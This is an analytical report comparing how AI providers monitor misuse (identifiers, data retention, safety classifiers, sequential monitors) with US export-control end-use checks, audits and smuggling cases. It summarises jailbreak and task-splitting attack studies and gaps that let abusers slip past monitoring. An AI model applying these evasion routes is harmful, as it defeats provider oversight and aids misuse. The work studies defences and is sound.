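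Identifiers let a provider link the twenty requests into a history. Anthropic says it can then pinpoint violations more precisely, and OpenAI can block a single identifier. Intermediaries can pass the identifier along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how its gateway, which forwards requests to many companies' models, puts the identifier in the field that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta expects. If the first provider is unavailable and the gateway switches to another, it sends the identifier with the request.

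User identifiers leave gaps even when every company cooperates. OpenAI suggests that developers send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, so a block may last only until the visitor opens a new session. The identifier also does not carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so developers have to attach it in each one.

OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so if it blocks a client by mistake, the startup would presumably have to give that client a new one. A startup that cared more about fees than about abuse could do the same for a guilty client, and OpenAI would see only a new user. The identifier therefore works well only when the developer wants to get rid of abusers.

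Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of tools. He assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on the use of a trained model, and found that 15 already had a working commercial basis. But he judged them ready only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that deployed the model itself.

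### Monitoring with zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the content of a request after processing it. Customers with confidential data often want this, and providers usually require them to apply for it. OpenAI sees less of what these customers' users do, and it makes the customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

The provider can still keep some records. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. An investigator could learn from them that an account triggered a cyber warning nine times in a month, but not whether those requests came from a hospital's own security team. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material and reviews them by hand.

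In June 2026, Anthropic decided that its strongest models needed 30-day data retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied this requirement to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. It covered every platform, including Bedrock, and customers who already had zero retention for older models. Anthropic gave espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

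Anthropic relaxed its retention policy after customers objected. Its *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default for the Fable and Mythos models, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Some products built on Claude may offer the same option to their business customers. Real-time classifiers still run on all this traffic. The arrangement is meant to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026 and planned to roll out in phases from the autumn.

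Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to handle them.

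For a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen key, alerting the customer is probably better than having Anthropic investigate. The bank knows who was on shift and what they were supposed to be doing, and it wants to catch whoever is misusing the model. Alerts work less well for an intermediary whose paying client is the one misusing the model, because the intermediary may lose money by acting on them. If the customer itself is misusing the model, the alert warns the people responsible for the misuse.

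OpenAI's alternative leaves the company with slightly more information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its earlier checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. A new system, Private Safety Processing, lets software look for patterns across related interactions while the customer holds the content or the keys to it. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act.

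OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for certain models by notifying the customer in writing, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But the notice gives a customer who is misusing the models time to stop or move elsewhere.

On cloud marketplaces, logging rules depend on the model and the customer's contract. Unless the model's provider has approved an exemption, Google Cloud logs all prompts and answers for models it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, and keeps them for up to 30 days. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier has found something suspicious. Customers who have negotiated a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, so Google may scrutinize its largest customers the least.

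### What experiments on misuse classifiers have found

Classifiers have worked well in tests where the forbidden content is fairly easy to define. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers, using artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They focused on chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

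Human testers also spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests, and the low refusal figure comes from a later version. When Anthropic opened the later version to public attack in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the test.

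*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening system that used about one-fortieth of the computing of the team's own single-stage version. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that needs more computing. The second check reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, so it can catch attacks that are missed when answers are judged alone. The system also uses probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity. A router couldn't copy the probes, because it has no access to that activity. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

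These results are encouraging for questions that hardly anyone should be asking in detail. They are less informative about end-use restrictions such as the ban on surveillance, where the same text may be acceptable from one customer and forbidden from another. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) sent 55 plain requests for surveillance help to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 and judged that it gave substantive guidance for 33. Another 55 prompts used jailbreak techniques, and 40 succeeded. Some replies began with a refusal and then supplied instructions or working code.

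Some of the requests could have been ordinary technical tasks, such as building facial recognition across several cameras. Hussain and Vincent developed their prompts by trial and error against ChatGPT and warn that the rates apply only to these prompts. They measured the chatbot's answers, and OpenAI might have flagged the account without blocking the reply. Still, in spring 2026 ChatGPT would often have given a company some help with a covert camera network.

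Experiments on monitoring across several requests are newer. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, built sets of questions that leading models consistently refused and weaker open models could not answer. They found that splitting such tasks into innocent-looking parts was effective for getting help. They recommend "stateful" defences, which take a user's earlier requests into account.

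Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested a defence of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They collected harmful question-answering, image-generation and agent tasks that had been split into harmless-looking steps. On average, 87% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o. They then had a small, inexpensive model reread the accumulated steps each time a new one arrived. With a carefully written prompt, this monitor had a defence success rate of 93%, and it still worked when they mixed in unrelated tasks. They report that the method cut costs by 90% and delay by half.

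This is good evidence that reading requests together helps detect harmful tasks, and that it need not cost much. But the monitor received every step of a task in order. A provider may receive the steps through several accounts, or mixed with requests from a thousand other people under one key, and some steps may go to a competitor. Harmful tasks were also far more common in the test than in real traffic, where a much smaller share of alerts would therefore be correct.

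### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are misusing the service. Its detector flags 95% of the accounts misusing the service and 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 accounts correctly and 9,999 wrongly, so fewer than 9% of the 10,949 flagged accounts are misusing the service.

The figures are invented, but they show what matters most.

| Assumptions | Guilty accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
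|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| Only 100 misusers among the 10 million | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| False alarms cut to 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 48.7% |
| Second review confirms 90% of correct flags and 1% of false ones | 855 | 100 | 89.5% |
| Second review without the text confirms 60% and 10% | 570 | 1,000 | 36.3% |

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only 50 correct flags and leave the share of flags that are correct at about 9%. Reducing false alarms or reviewing flagged accounts a second time would raise that share much more. After a good second review, the provider could suspend the accounts still flagged, and about one in ten suspensions would be a mistake. However, the provider would miss 145 misusers instead of 50.

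At 15 minutes per flag, the second review would take about 2,700 hours, roughly a year and a half of one person's work. A large provider could afford that, unless the detector produces a new batch every week. A cheaper automated check could screen the flags first, as in the two-stage classifier.

The last row shows why zero data retention matters so much at this stage. I assume only that the reviewer sees labels but no prompts, and most of the suspended accounts are then innocent.

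 Real reviewers might do better or worse than this.

The table also assumes that the second review makes different mistakes from the first. A professional security tester's requests closely resemble an intruder's, so the classifier and the reviewer may both mistake the tester for an intruder. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of the false flags and still confirmed 90% of the correct ones, only about 30% of the confirmed accounts would have been flagged correctly.

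Agents make false flags a bigger problem because they send so many requests. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of calls at random, an innocent agent that made 1,000 calls would have about a 39% chance of at least one false flag. A hosted product that sent 100,000 calls a day would collect about 50 daily. This is a good reason for OpenAI to act on repeated flags rather than a single one. However, a threshold suited to one person's account will be far too low for a busy product with a shared key, and raising it to suit the product could hide one persistent abuser.

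### The privacy case against deeper inspection

Storing and reading more traffic would improve several of these numbers, but the traffic includes legal advice, medical records, details of unreleased products and other people's secrets. A law firm may have no right to let a model provider's staff read a client's file. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users much more directly than monitoring the training of a model.

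Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it. OpenAI deletes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs for the *New York Times* copyright case, including some that users had deleted. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* describes the order and reports OpenAI's statement that the order did not affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI never had their data.

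DeepLearning.AI also criticises the new schemes. Software has to read a prompt to scan it, so promising that employees can't see the data is weaker than promising that the company's systems can't. At the time, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria by which it judges a request unsafe, so customers had to trust the review without knowing what would trigger it.

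Anthropic says that, by default, no employee can read the conversations it retains for its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do so. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires it to keep. According to DeepLearning.AI, it can keep flagged material for up to two years.

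A more ambitious reply is to make inspection possible without routine human access. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and confidential computing could do this. Confidential computing processes data inside a protected part of a chip, and remote attestation lets outsiders check which software is running there. A customer could then verify some of the limits on access instead of relying on a policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

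Appeals are difficult because the provider has only a label, and the text needed to judge the dispute is in the customer's hands. Under OpenAI's system, a customer who disputes a flag can choose to share the relevant text. An honest security company will probably do so if its contracts allow it, but a law firm with an equally good explanation may have to withhold it. A guilty customer will withhold it too, so when OpenAI doesn't receive the text, it must decide whether to cut off a paying customer based on a category and a severity score.

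Competition also limits how much a provider can inspect. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 under the June retention rule, according to DeepLearning.AI, and the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt it too. That same month, OpenAI published its promise to keep offering zero retention.

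## What government audits found about end-use checks

A model provider that suspects misuse may have only a category and a severity score as evidence, and usually has no right to visit the customer. BIS officers, by contrast, can visit a foreign buyer and ask to see the goods, and a buyer who refuses may lose access to American technology. In 2026 the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published two reports on these end-use checks. Most of the failures it found were in the office work around the visits: choosing what to inspect, keeping records and acting on the results.

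### The five steps and three ratings

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports 1,840 completed end-use checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before shipment, although the bureau processes about 30,500 licence applications a year.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General divides a check into five steps.

| Step | Who is responsible | What they do |
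|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Export compliance specialist | Searches shipping, licence and intelligence records for a risky deal and asks for approval to check it |
| Scheduling | Specialist and export control officer | Notify the foreign government or company and arrange a date, with help from the US embassy |
| Inspection | Officer posted abroad, or agents sent from the United States | Visit the site, look for the item, collect evidence and recommend a rating |
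| Documentation | Specialist, then a supervisor | The specialist records the result; the supervisor decides the final rating and closes the check |
| Reporting | Specialist | Adds the parties to a watch list after a bad result and starts any further action |

A favourable rating means the buyer's use of the item complies fully with the licence and the rules. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a breach, such as unauthorised use or an item that had gone to someone else. The specialist should then open an investigative lead, which may become a case.

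Parties to a check rated unfavourable, or rated unverified because it was incomplete, should go on BIS's watch list, which flags their future licence applications for closer screening. Placement on the published Unverified List is a separate and more serious step, and specialists have some discretion over whom to nominate.

### One check for every 14,600 exports

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. In fiscal years 2020 to 2024, BIS approved 642 of these checks for 9,349,553 exports, or about one for every 14,600. The number of checks per year ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

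The percentage measures how much BIS chose to inspect, not how many goods were diverted. Most exports are not sensitive. BIS raised this objection to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, saying that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that farm goods, for example, do not need a national security inspection. The objection is fair, but coverage would still be low if the percentage counted only sensitive exports. If only one in a hundred exports to China and Hong Kong had been worth inspecting (an invented figure), BIS would have approved a check on about one in 146 of them.

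To estimate a diversion rate, BIS would have to inspect a random sample of sensitive exports and trace each item. It instead picks deals that look suspicious, so bad results are probably more common among its checks than among sensitive exports in general. But some favourable ratings may also be wrong, because a buyer may know when the officer is coming, and prosecutors in the 2026 Supermicro server case allege that smugglers staged an inspection.

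Model providers also learn about misuse mainly from the cases they chose to investigate. They could review accounts at random without sending anyone abroad, but they would need a very large sample. If one account in 10,000 is misusing a service, a reviewer would have to check about 10,000 random accounts, on average, to find one.

### Choosing what to inspect

The audit of checks relating to Russia and Belarus, published in May 2026, covers fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS was already refusing licences for sensitive goods bound for either country, so specialists looked for shipments that might reach them through other countries. Of the 676 checks, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

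Officers found signs of a breach in 5.6% of these checks. BIS told the auditors that almost 20% had not been favourable and that this showed the checks were effective, but officers had been unable to complete most of that 20%. Even a high rate would not show that the specialists were choosing checks well unless BIS compared it with the rate from another way of choosing.

There is reason to doubt that the checks were well targeted. Eight specialists selected them, and most did not tell the auditors that they used BIS's written targeting guidelines. One had never come across the guidelines. One specialist searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a risk assessment for their region. They also kept no records of the analysis behind their choices, so a supervisor could not work out later why one shipment got a visit and a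 similar one did not.

The specialists also had poor tools. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked the results in spreadsheets. BIS's case system could not merge data from different sources or suggest shipments to check. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export systems, so they worked from spreadsheets their colleagues had prepared. The auditors concluded that BIS could not really measure how much the checks improved compliance.

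BIS accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations and disputed two:

- **A cost study for automated tools.** BIS called this redundant because it was already working on such tools, subject to funding. The auditors accepted the answer and counted the recommendation as implemented.
- **An assessment of how many high-risk shipments to check.** BIS replied that an arbitrary number would encourage officers to rush. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan, and asked it to reconsider.

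BIS's worry about quotas is reasonable, but an agency can estimate how many checks it needs without setting a target for each officer. The estimate would also help Congress decide how many officers to fund.

Providers are well ahead of BIS on automation, because a classifier can score every request the same way. The inconsistency is more likely to return when people take over from the classifier. Two investigators could treat similar accounts differently, and unless they write down their reasons, neither a manager nor a customer who appeals can tell why.

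### Bad results that led nowhere

When the auditors examined the 642 checks for China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open in BIS's system. Officers had never made 23 of the visits, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. (The public version of the audit blacks out what the goods were.)

Officers had carried out most of the other 76, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for this after a favourable check and five after any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In five cases the specialist had not opened an investigative lead, and in 13 they had not added the Chinese parties to the watch list. A company could therefore get an unfavourable result and apply for another licence without the extra screening.

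The backlog arose partly because BIS's software could not send reminders, so supervisors had to open each record to see whether it was overdue. Managers learned of it from the auditors.

BIS was also slow to act on the Russia and Belarus checks. A BIS official told the auditors that a party should go on the watch list within days. For the 94 unverified checks, this is what happened:

| When BIS added the party to the watch list | Checks |
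|---|---|
| Promptly | 26 |
| After 60 to 180 days | 20 |
| After 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| After more than a year | 23 |
| Not at all | 15 |

The longest delay was 706 days. BIS added 19 of the parties only after the auditors asked about them. BIS blamed the heavy workload when sanctions on Russia increased. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead.

Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led to an entry on the public Unverified List. Specialists said they should have nominated the parties in another 19 for the list. One of those parties was a company that had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to have received the goods. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

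The auditors also planned to examine how BIS prosecutes violations, but too few cases had closed to assess. During the period they studied, BIS opened 290 cases relating to Russia or Belarus and closed seven. Such cases usually take four to five years, so the low number of closures is not in itself evidence of failure. The delay makes the early steps more important, because a suspected diverter may keep trading for years before BIS can penalise it.

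BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit but objected to the finding that it had not taken "adequate action". It argued that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement and blamed weaknesses left by the previous administration. The auditors replied that checks are BIS's main way of verifying that goods are where they should be.

BIS penalties have increased since then. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that they rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He also cited a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over the illegal transshipment of chip-making equipment. Large fines give exporters a reason to be careful, but they do little about a foreign buyer whose failed check remains unread in a database.

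A provider could avoid some of these failures with ordinary software, for example by automatically limiting an account when a case passes its deadline. Cases that need a person to act, such as by asking a routing service who its customer is, could still wait in a queue, and outsiders would probably not find out. BIS's backlog became public because an independent office could search its files and interview its staff, and model providers have no equivalent of an inspector general.

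### Missing evidence

The auditors reviewed 157 of the Russia and Belarus checks in detail, including all the unfavourable and unverified ones. For 111 of these (71%), BIS's system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of the 111. For seven, they could find no documents, not even the officer's report. The 71% figure may not apply to all 676 checks, because the auditors reviewed only 25 of the favourable ones.

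Missing evidence affects the ratings as well as the archive. Supervisors relied on the officer's summary to decide the final rating, and specialists sometimes left out the photographs, emails or shipping documents. Without these, a supervisor had little chance of noticing that an officer had misunderstood what they saw.

The Inspector General had warned BIS in 2020 that specialists were using different methods, that some data were inaccurate and that some checks had stayed open for years. BIS agreed to write procedures, but the guides it produced covered only data entry.

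The State Department has had similar trouble with arms sales. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that the department had told Congress of three end-use violations since 2019. The department knew of other incidents but could not show that it had decided whether most of them met the legal test for reporting.

For a model provider, some of these gaps are deliberate. Under zero data retention, a second reviewer may have even less information than a BIS supervisor reading a summary.

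### When the buyer refuses

The State Department runs its own end-use checks on defence exports, such as weapons and military technical data, through the Blue Lantern programme. In fiscal year 2025 it started more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27% were unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The year before, the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* put the share at more than a third.

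The most common reason for an unfavourable result in 2025 was that the foreign party refused to cooperate, which happened in 55 cases, up from 32. In 29 cases officials had damaging information about the party or thought it unreliable. In 20 cases they could not confirm an order or the receipt of goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed.

Like BIS, the State Department targets exports it considers suspicious, so the 27% figure does not measure the share of all American defence exports that buyers divert. The department stresses that it does not choose cases at random, according to Jensen, who reviewed the programme's reports for 2009 to 2011. The regional figures are also unstable. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50%, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the checks started that year.

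The two agencies also count refusals differently. When a buyer won't cooperate, the State Department records an unfavourable result, while BIS would normally rate the check unverified. Blue Lantern's 27% is therefore more comparable to the 20% of BIS's Russia and Belarus checks rated unfavourable or unverified than to the 5.6% rated unfavourable. Even then, the programmes cover different goods and risks.

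When an officer cannot get in to carry out an end-use check, the officer has to rely on what the US government can do afterwards. In September 2025, BIS added an Indian company, AR Sales, to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), BIS listed the company because it had diverted or tried to divert American goods to Russia, and because its evasive behaviour had prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate.

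The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put pressure on the host country. In its November 2026 rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. For a model provider, the equivalent of the host country is usually an intermediary, such as a reseller that won't name its client, and the most the provider can do is stop serving it.

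### How many inspectors there are

During the two years covered by the Russia and Belarus audit, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst posted in ten places. Two special agents also travelled from the United States to make checks elsewhere. BIS had 12 officers abroad in June 2025, when Kessler asked Congress to fund 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026, Kessler said there were 25, and he wanted 65.

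BIS requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from the $235 million Congress provided for 2026, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Kessler said the request would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. Congress decides the final amounts.

The extra officers would help, but they could inspect only a small fraction of exports, so BIS would still depend on choosing the right shipments to check. Officers abroad made about 88% of the 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, or about 135 each if there were 12 of them throughout the year. At that pace, 65 officers could make about 8,800 checks a year. If they all worked only on China and Hong Kong, they could cover about one in 200 of the exports sent there in 2024.

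Some people who make end-use checks also have other jobs. GAO found that BIS used staff from the Commerce Department's trade promotion agency to check firearms exports. An employee might introduce an American company to a foreign firearms distributor and later have to inspect that distributor, which could lead to restrictions on the same sales. Neither agency had guidance on separating the two duties. In 2019 the State Department Office of Inspector General found that the diplomats making Blue Lantern checks had no standard training programme.

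The conflict of interest is more direct for a model provider, which earns money from the customers it investigates. An account manager who has just won a large contract is a poor judge of whether the client's explanation is convincing. The provider can give the decision to a separate team, but that team still works for a company that wants the revenue.

### What to do when nobody answers

The unverified rating keeps an incomplete check from counting as a pass, but in the audited cases, often no action followed. A provider needs a rule for what to do when an intermediary ignores its questions or can't answer them.

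In the example of the startup that sells security check-ups, one client's scans have returned machine names that suggest a hospital, and Anthropic asks the startup whether the hospital agreed to the scans. The startup might produce a letter of permission, refuse to discuss its client or never reply. If Anthropic has set no deadline and no default action for when no answer comes, the startup benefits from not answering.

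Anthropic could instead give the startup a week to answer, then block further scanning for that client until the startup does. Its software could apply the limit automatically, without waiting for somebody to update a list. A week would be too long for urgent risks, so Anthropic might have to block the scanning before asking questions.

The default response to flagged accounts should probably be mild in ordinary cases, because most of these accounts may be innocent and some honest customers can't share the evidence that would clear them. BIS's watch list is a useful model because it leads to closer screening, not an automatic ban. A provider could similarly restrict the risky activity and allow the client's other work.

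If the startup sends no user identifiers, Anthropic would have to restrict scanning for all thousand clients, which would give the startup a good commercial reason to send identifiers.

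## How controlled goods were diverted: court cases and trade data

A deadline helps when a buyer won't answer questions, but not when the buyer answers promptly, signs every form and lets the inspector in. US prosecutors say a buyer of the second kind helped send AI servers to China. The servers came from Supermicro, a Californian company that builds computers around Nvidia's chips.

### The Supermicro-linked case

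In March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Supermicro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states. Sun has since pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges, so most of the following account is still allegation.

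The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the required licence.

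Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often wrongly give that total as the amount smuggled. The department puts a figure only on the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million.

People familiar with the case identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and Alibaba as one of several final customers, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). US authorities had not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

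Supermicro's compliance staff noticed Company-1, which by mid-2024 had brought in nearly $100 million of revenue and ranked 11th among Supermicro's customers. Over the next year and a half, Supermicro and BIS stopped shipments or inspected the buyer five times.

| Date | Check or restriction | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Supermicro pauses shipments and starts an audit | Chang arranges for a "friendly" auditor |
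| April 2025 | Supermicro pauses shipments again | It soon lifts the pause |
| August 2025 | Supermicro makes a stricter audit | Sun and Chang fill warehouses with replica servers |
| Several days later | BIS asks for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 | The hold is still in force in March 2026 |
| December 2025 | A BIS officer inspects the servers | Sun stages replicas again and lies to the officer |

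Chang also helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space to run so many servers, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

The August audit took more work. Sun said he would need about 100 people, forklift operators and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse, as Gerut reported in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (2026). During the audit, Supermicro's compliance employee was off site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. Sun told Liaw afterwards that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, and Liaw placed new orders within days.

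Before the BIS visit in December, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas. A surveillance camera recorded them doing it. Sun then introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

The serial numbers were on stickers that came off, so they could not reliably identify the machines. The replicas did not work, so an inspector who switched on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed them. It is less clear whether the staging fooled BIS. The Justice Department calls it an attempt to pass the inspection but does not give the result, and BIS had asked for the hold on shipments about four months earlier.

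Supermicro had also reviewed its own exports while the alleged scheme was running. After its auditor, EY, resigned in October 2024, a board member examined 11 export transactions that EY had selected. She found no sign of attempts to evade the rules and judged the compliance programme reasonable, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*. A second board inquiry, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme or that Supermicro had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals, as Gerut reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). The finding about banned buyers provides little reassurance, because the alleged scheme used Company-1 as a buyer to which Supermicro could legally sell. Supermicro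 also disciplined or dismissed staff in sales, technical support and business development.

Sun changed his plea to guilty on 8 October 2026 on four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He made the plea under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. His plea does not establish the guilt of the others. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and his trial is set for March 2027. Constantin reports that Chang has not appeared in court, but Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded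 not guilty.

### Cases in which the seller knew the buyer

Supermicro says its own people deceived it. In several other large cases, the seller knew who the customer was, and the problem was how it interpreted the rules or what its staff chose to record.

In August 2020, BIS extended its controls on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to some foreign-made products that depended on American technology or equipment. Seagate, a hard drive maker, decided that the rule did not cover its drives and kept supplying Huawei. Its two main competitors stopped, which left Seagate as Huawei's only supplier of hard drives. Over the next 13 months, it sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion. The sales could be discovered without an informant because Seagate had said publicly that it would continue them. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, in quarterly instalments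 of $15 million over five years.

Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, also knew its customer. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had been on the Entity List since December 2020, so Applied needed a licence to supply it with American equipment. Applied sent partly built machines to its Korean subsidiary, which finished them and shipped them to SMIC. BIS argued that assembly in Korea did not remove the need for a licence. Applied told investors that in August 2022 it had received a subpoena about its Chinese shipments. It settled three and a half years later, in February 2026, for $252 million, which was twice the value of the shipments and the most that BIS could impose.

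The third case involves software, which makes it closer to the sale of model access. Cadence sells programs and hardware for designing chips. BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015 because of its work on supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons research. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center, until 2021. Some employees knew the two were the same. One told colleagues to use the centre's name in English and to write the university's only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025, about ten years after the first illegal sale and four after the last, and agreed to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties.

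A list of restricted parties helped little there because the name on the order was not on it. The employees who could have connected that name to the listed one had a reason not to. In the Seagate case, a list would have worked immediately if Seagate had agreed that it applied.

In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. It had made six exports through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003, and officials said that a senior sales director knew or had reason to know of the embargo. Gerut reports that Supermicro paid $150,000 to the Justice Department, $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury, about $455,000 in total. The sentencing memo described the fines as sufficient to deter other companies.

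### What trade data show about Russia

Court cases can show how a particular diversion worked, but they provide very little evidence about whether controls reduce the supply of a good. The best evidence on that question comes from trade with Russia after February 2022, when the United States, the EU and their allies restricted exports of chips, machine tools and many other products.

Researchers can't watch a box travel from Germany to Kazakhstan and on to Moscow. They can compare customs records for controlled and uncontrolled goods. Suppose monthly exports of controlled electronics from the EU to one of Russia's neighbours rise from $10 million to $40 million after the sanctions, while exports of similar uncontrolled goods rise from $10 million to $15 million. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, about $25 million a month needs another explanation, and rerouting to Russia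 is the obvious one. (These figures are invented.)

*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), a study for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and that exports of sanctioned goods rose more. But the extra trade was much smaller than the fall in direct exports to Russia, so it replaced only part of what Russia had lost.

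Another method compares export and import records for the same trade. If EU exporters declare more goods for Kazakhstan than Kazakhstan records as arriving, some may have gone elsewhere. In May 2023 the *Financial Times* estimated that more than $1 billion of sanctioned EU exports had gone missing in transit in this way.

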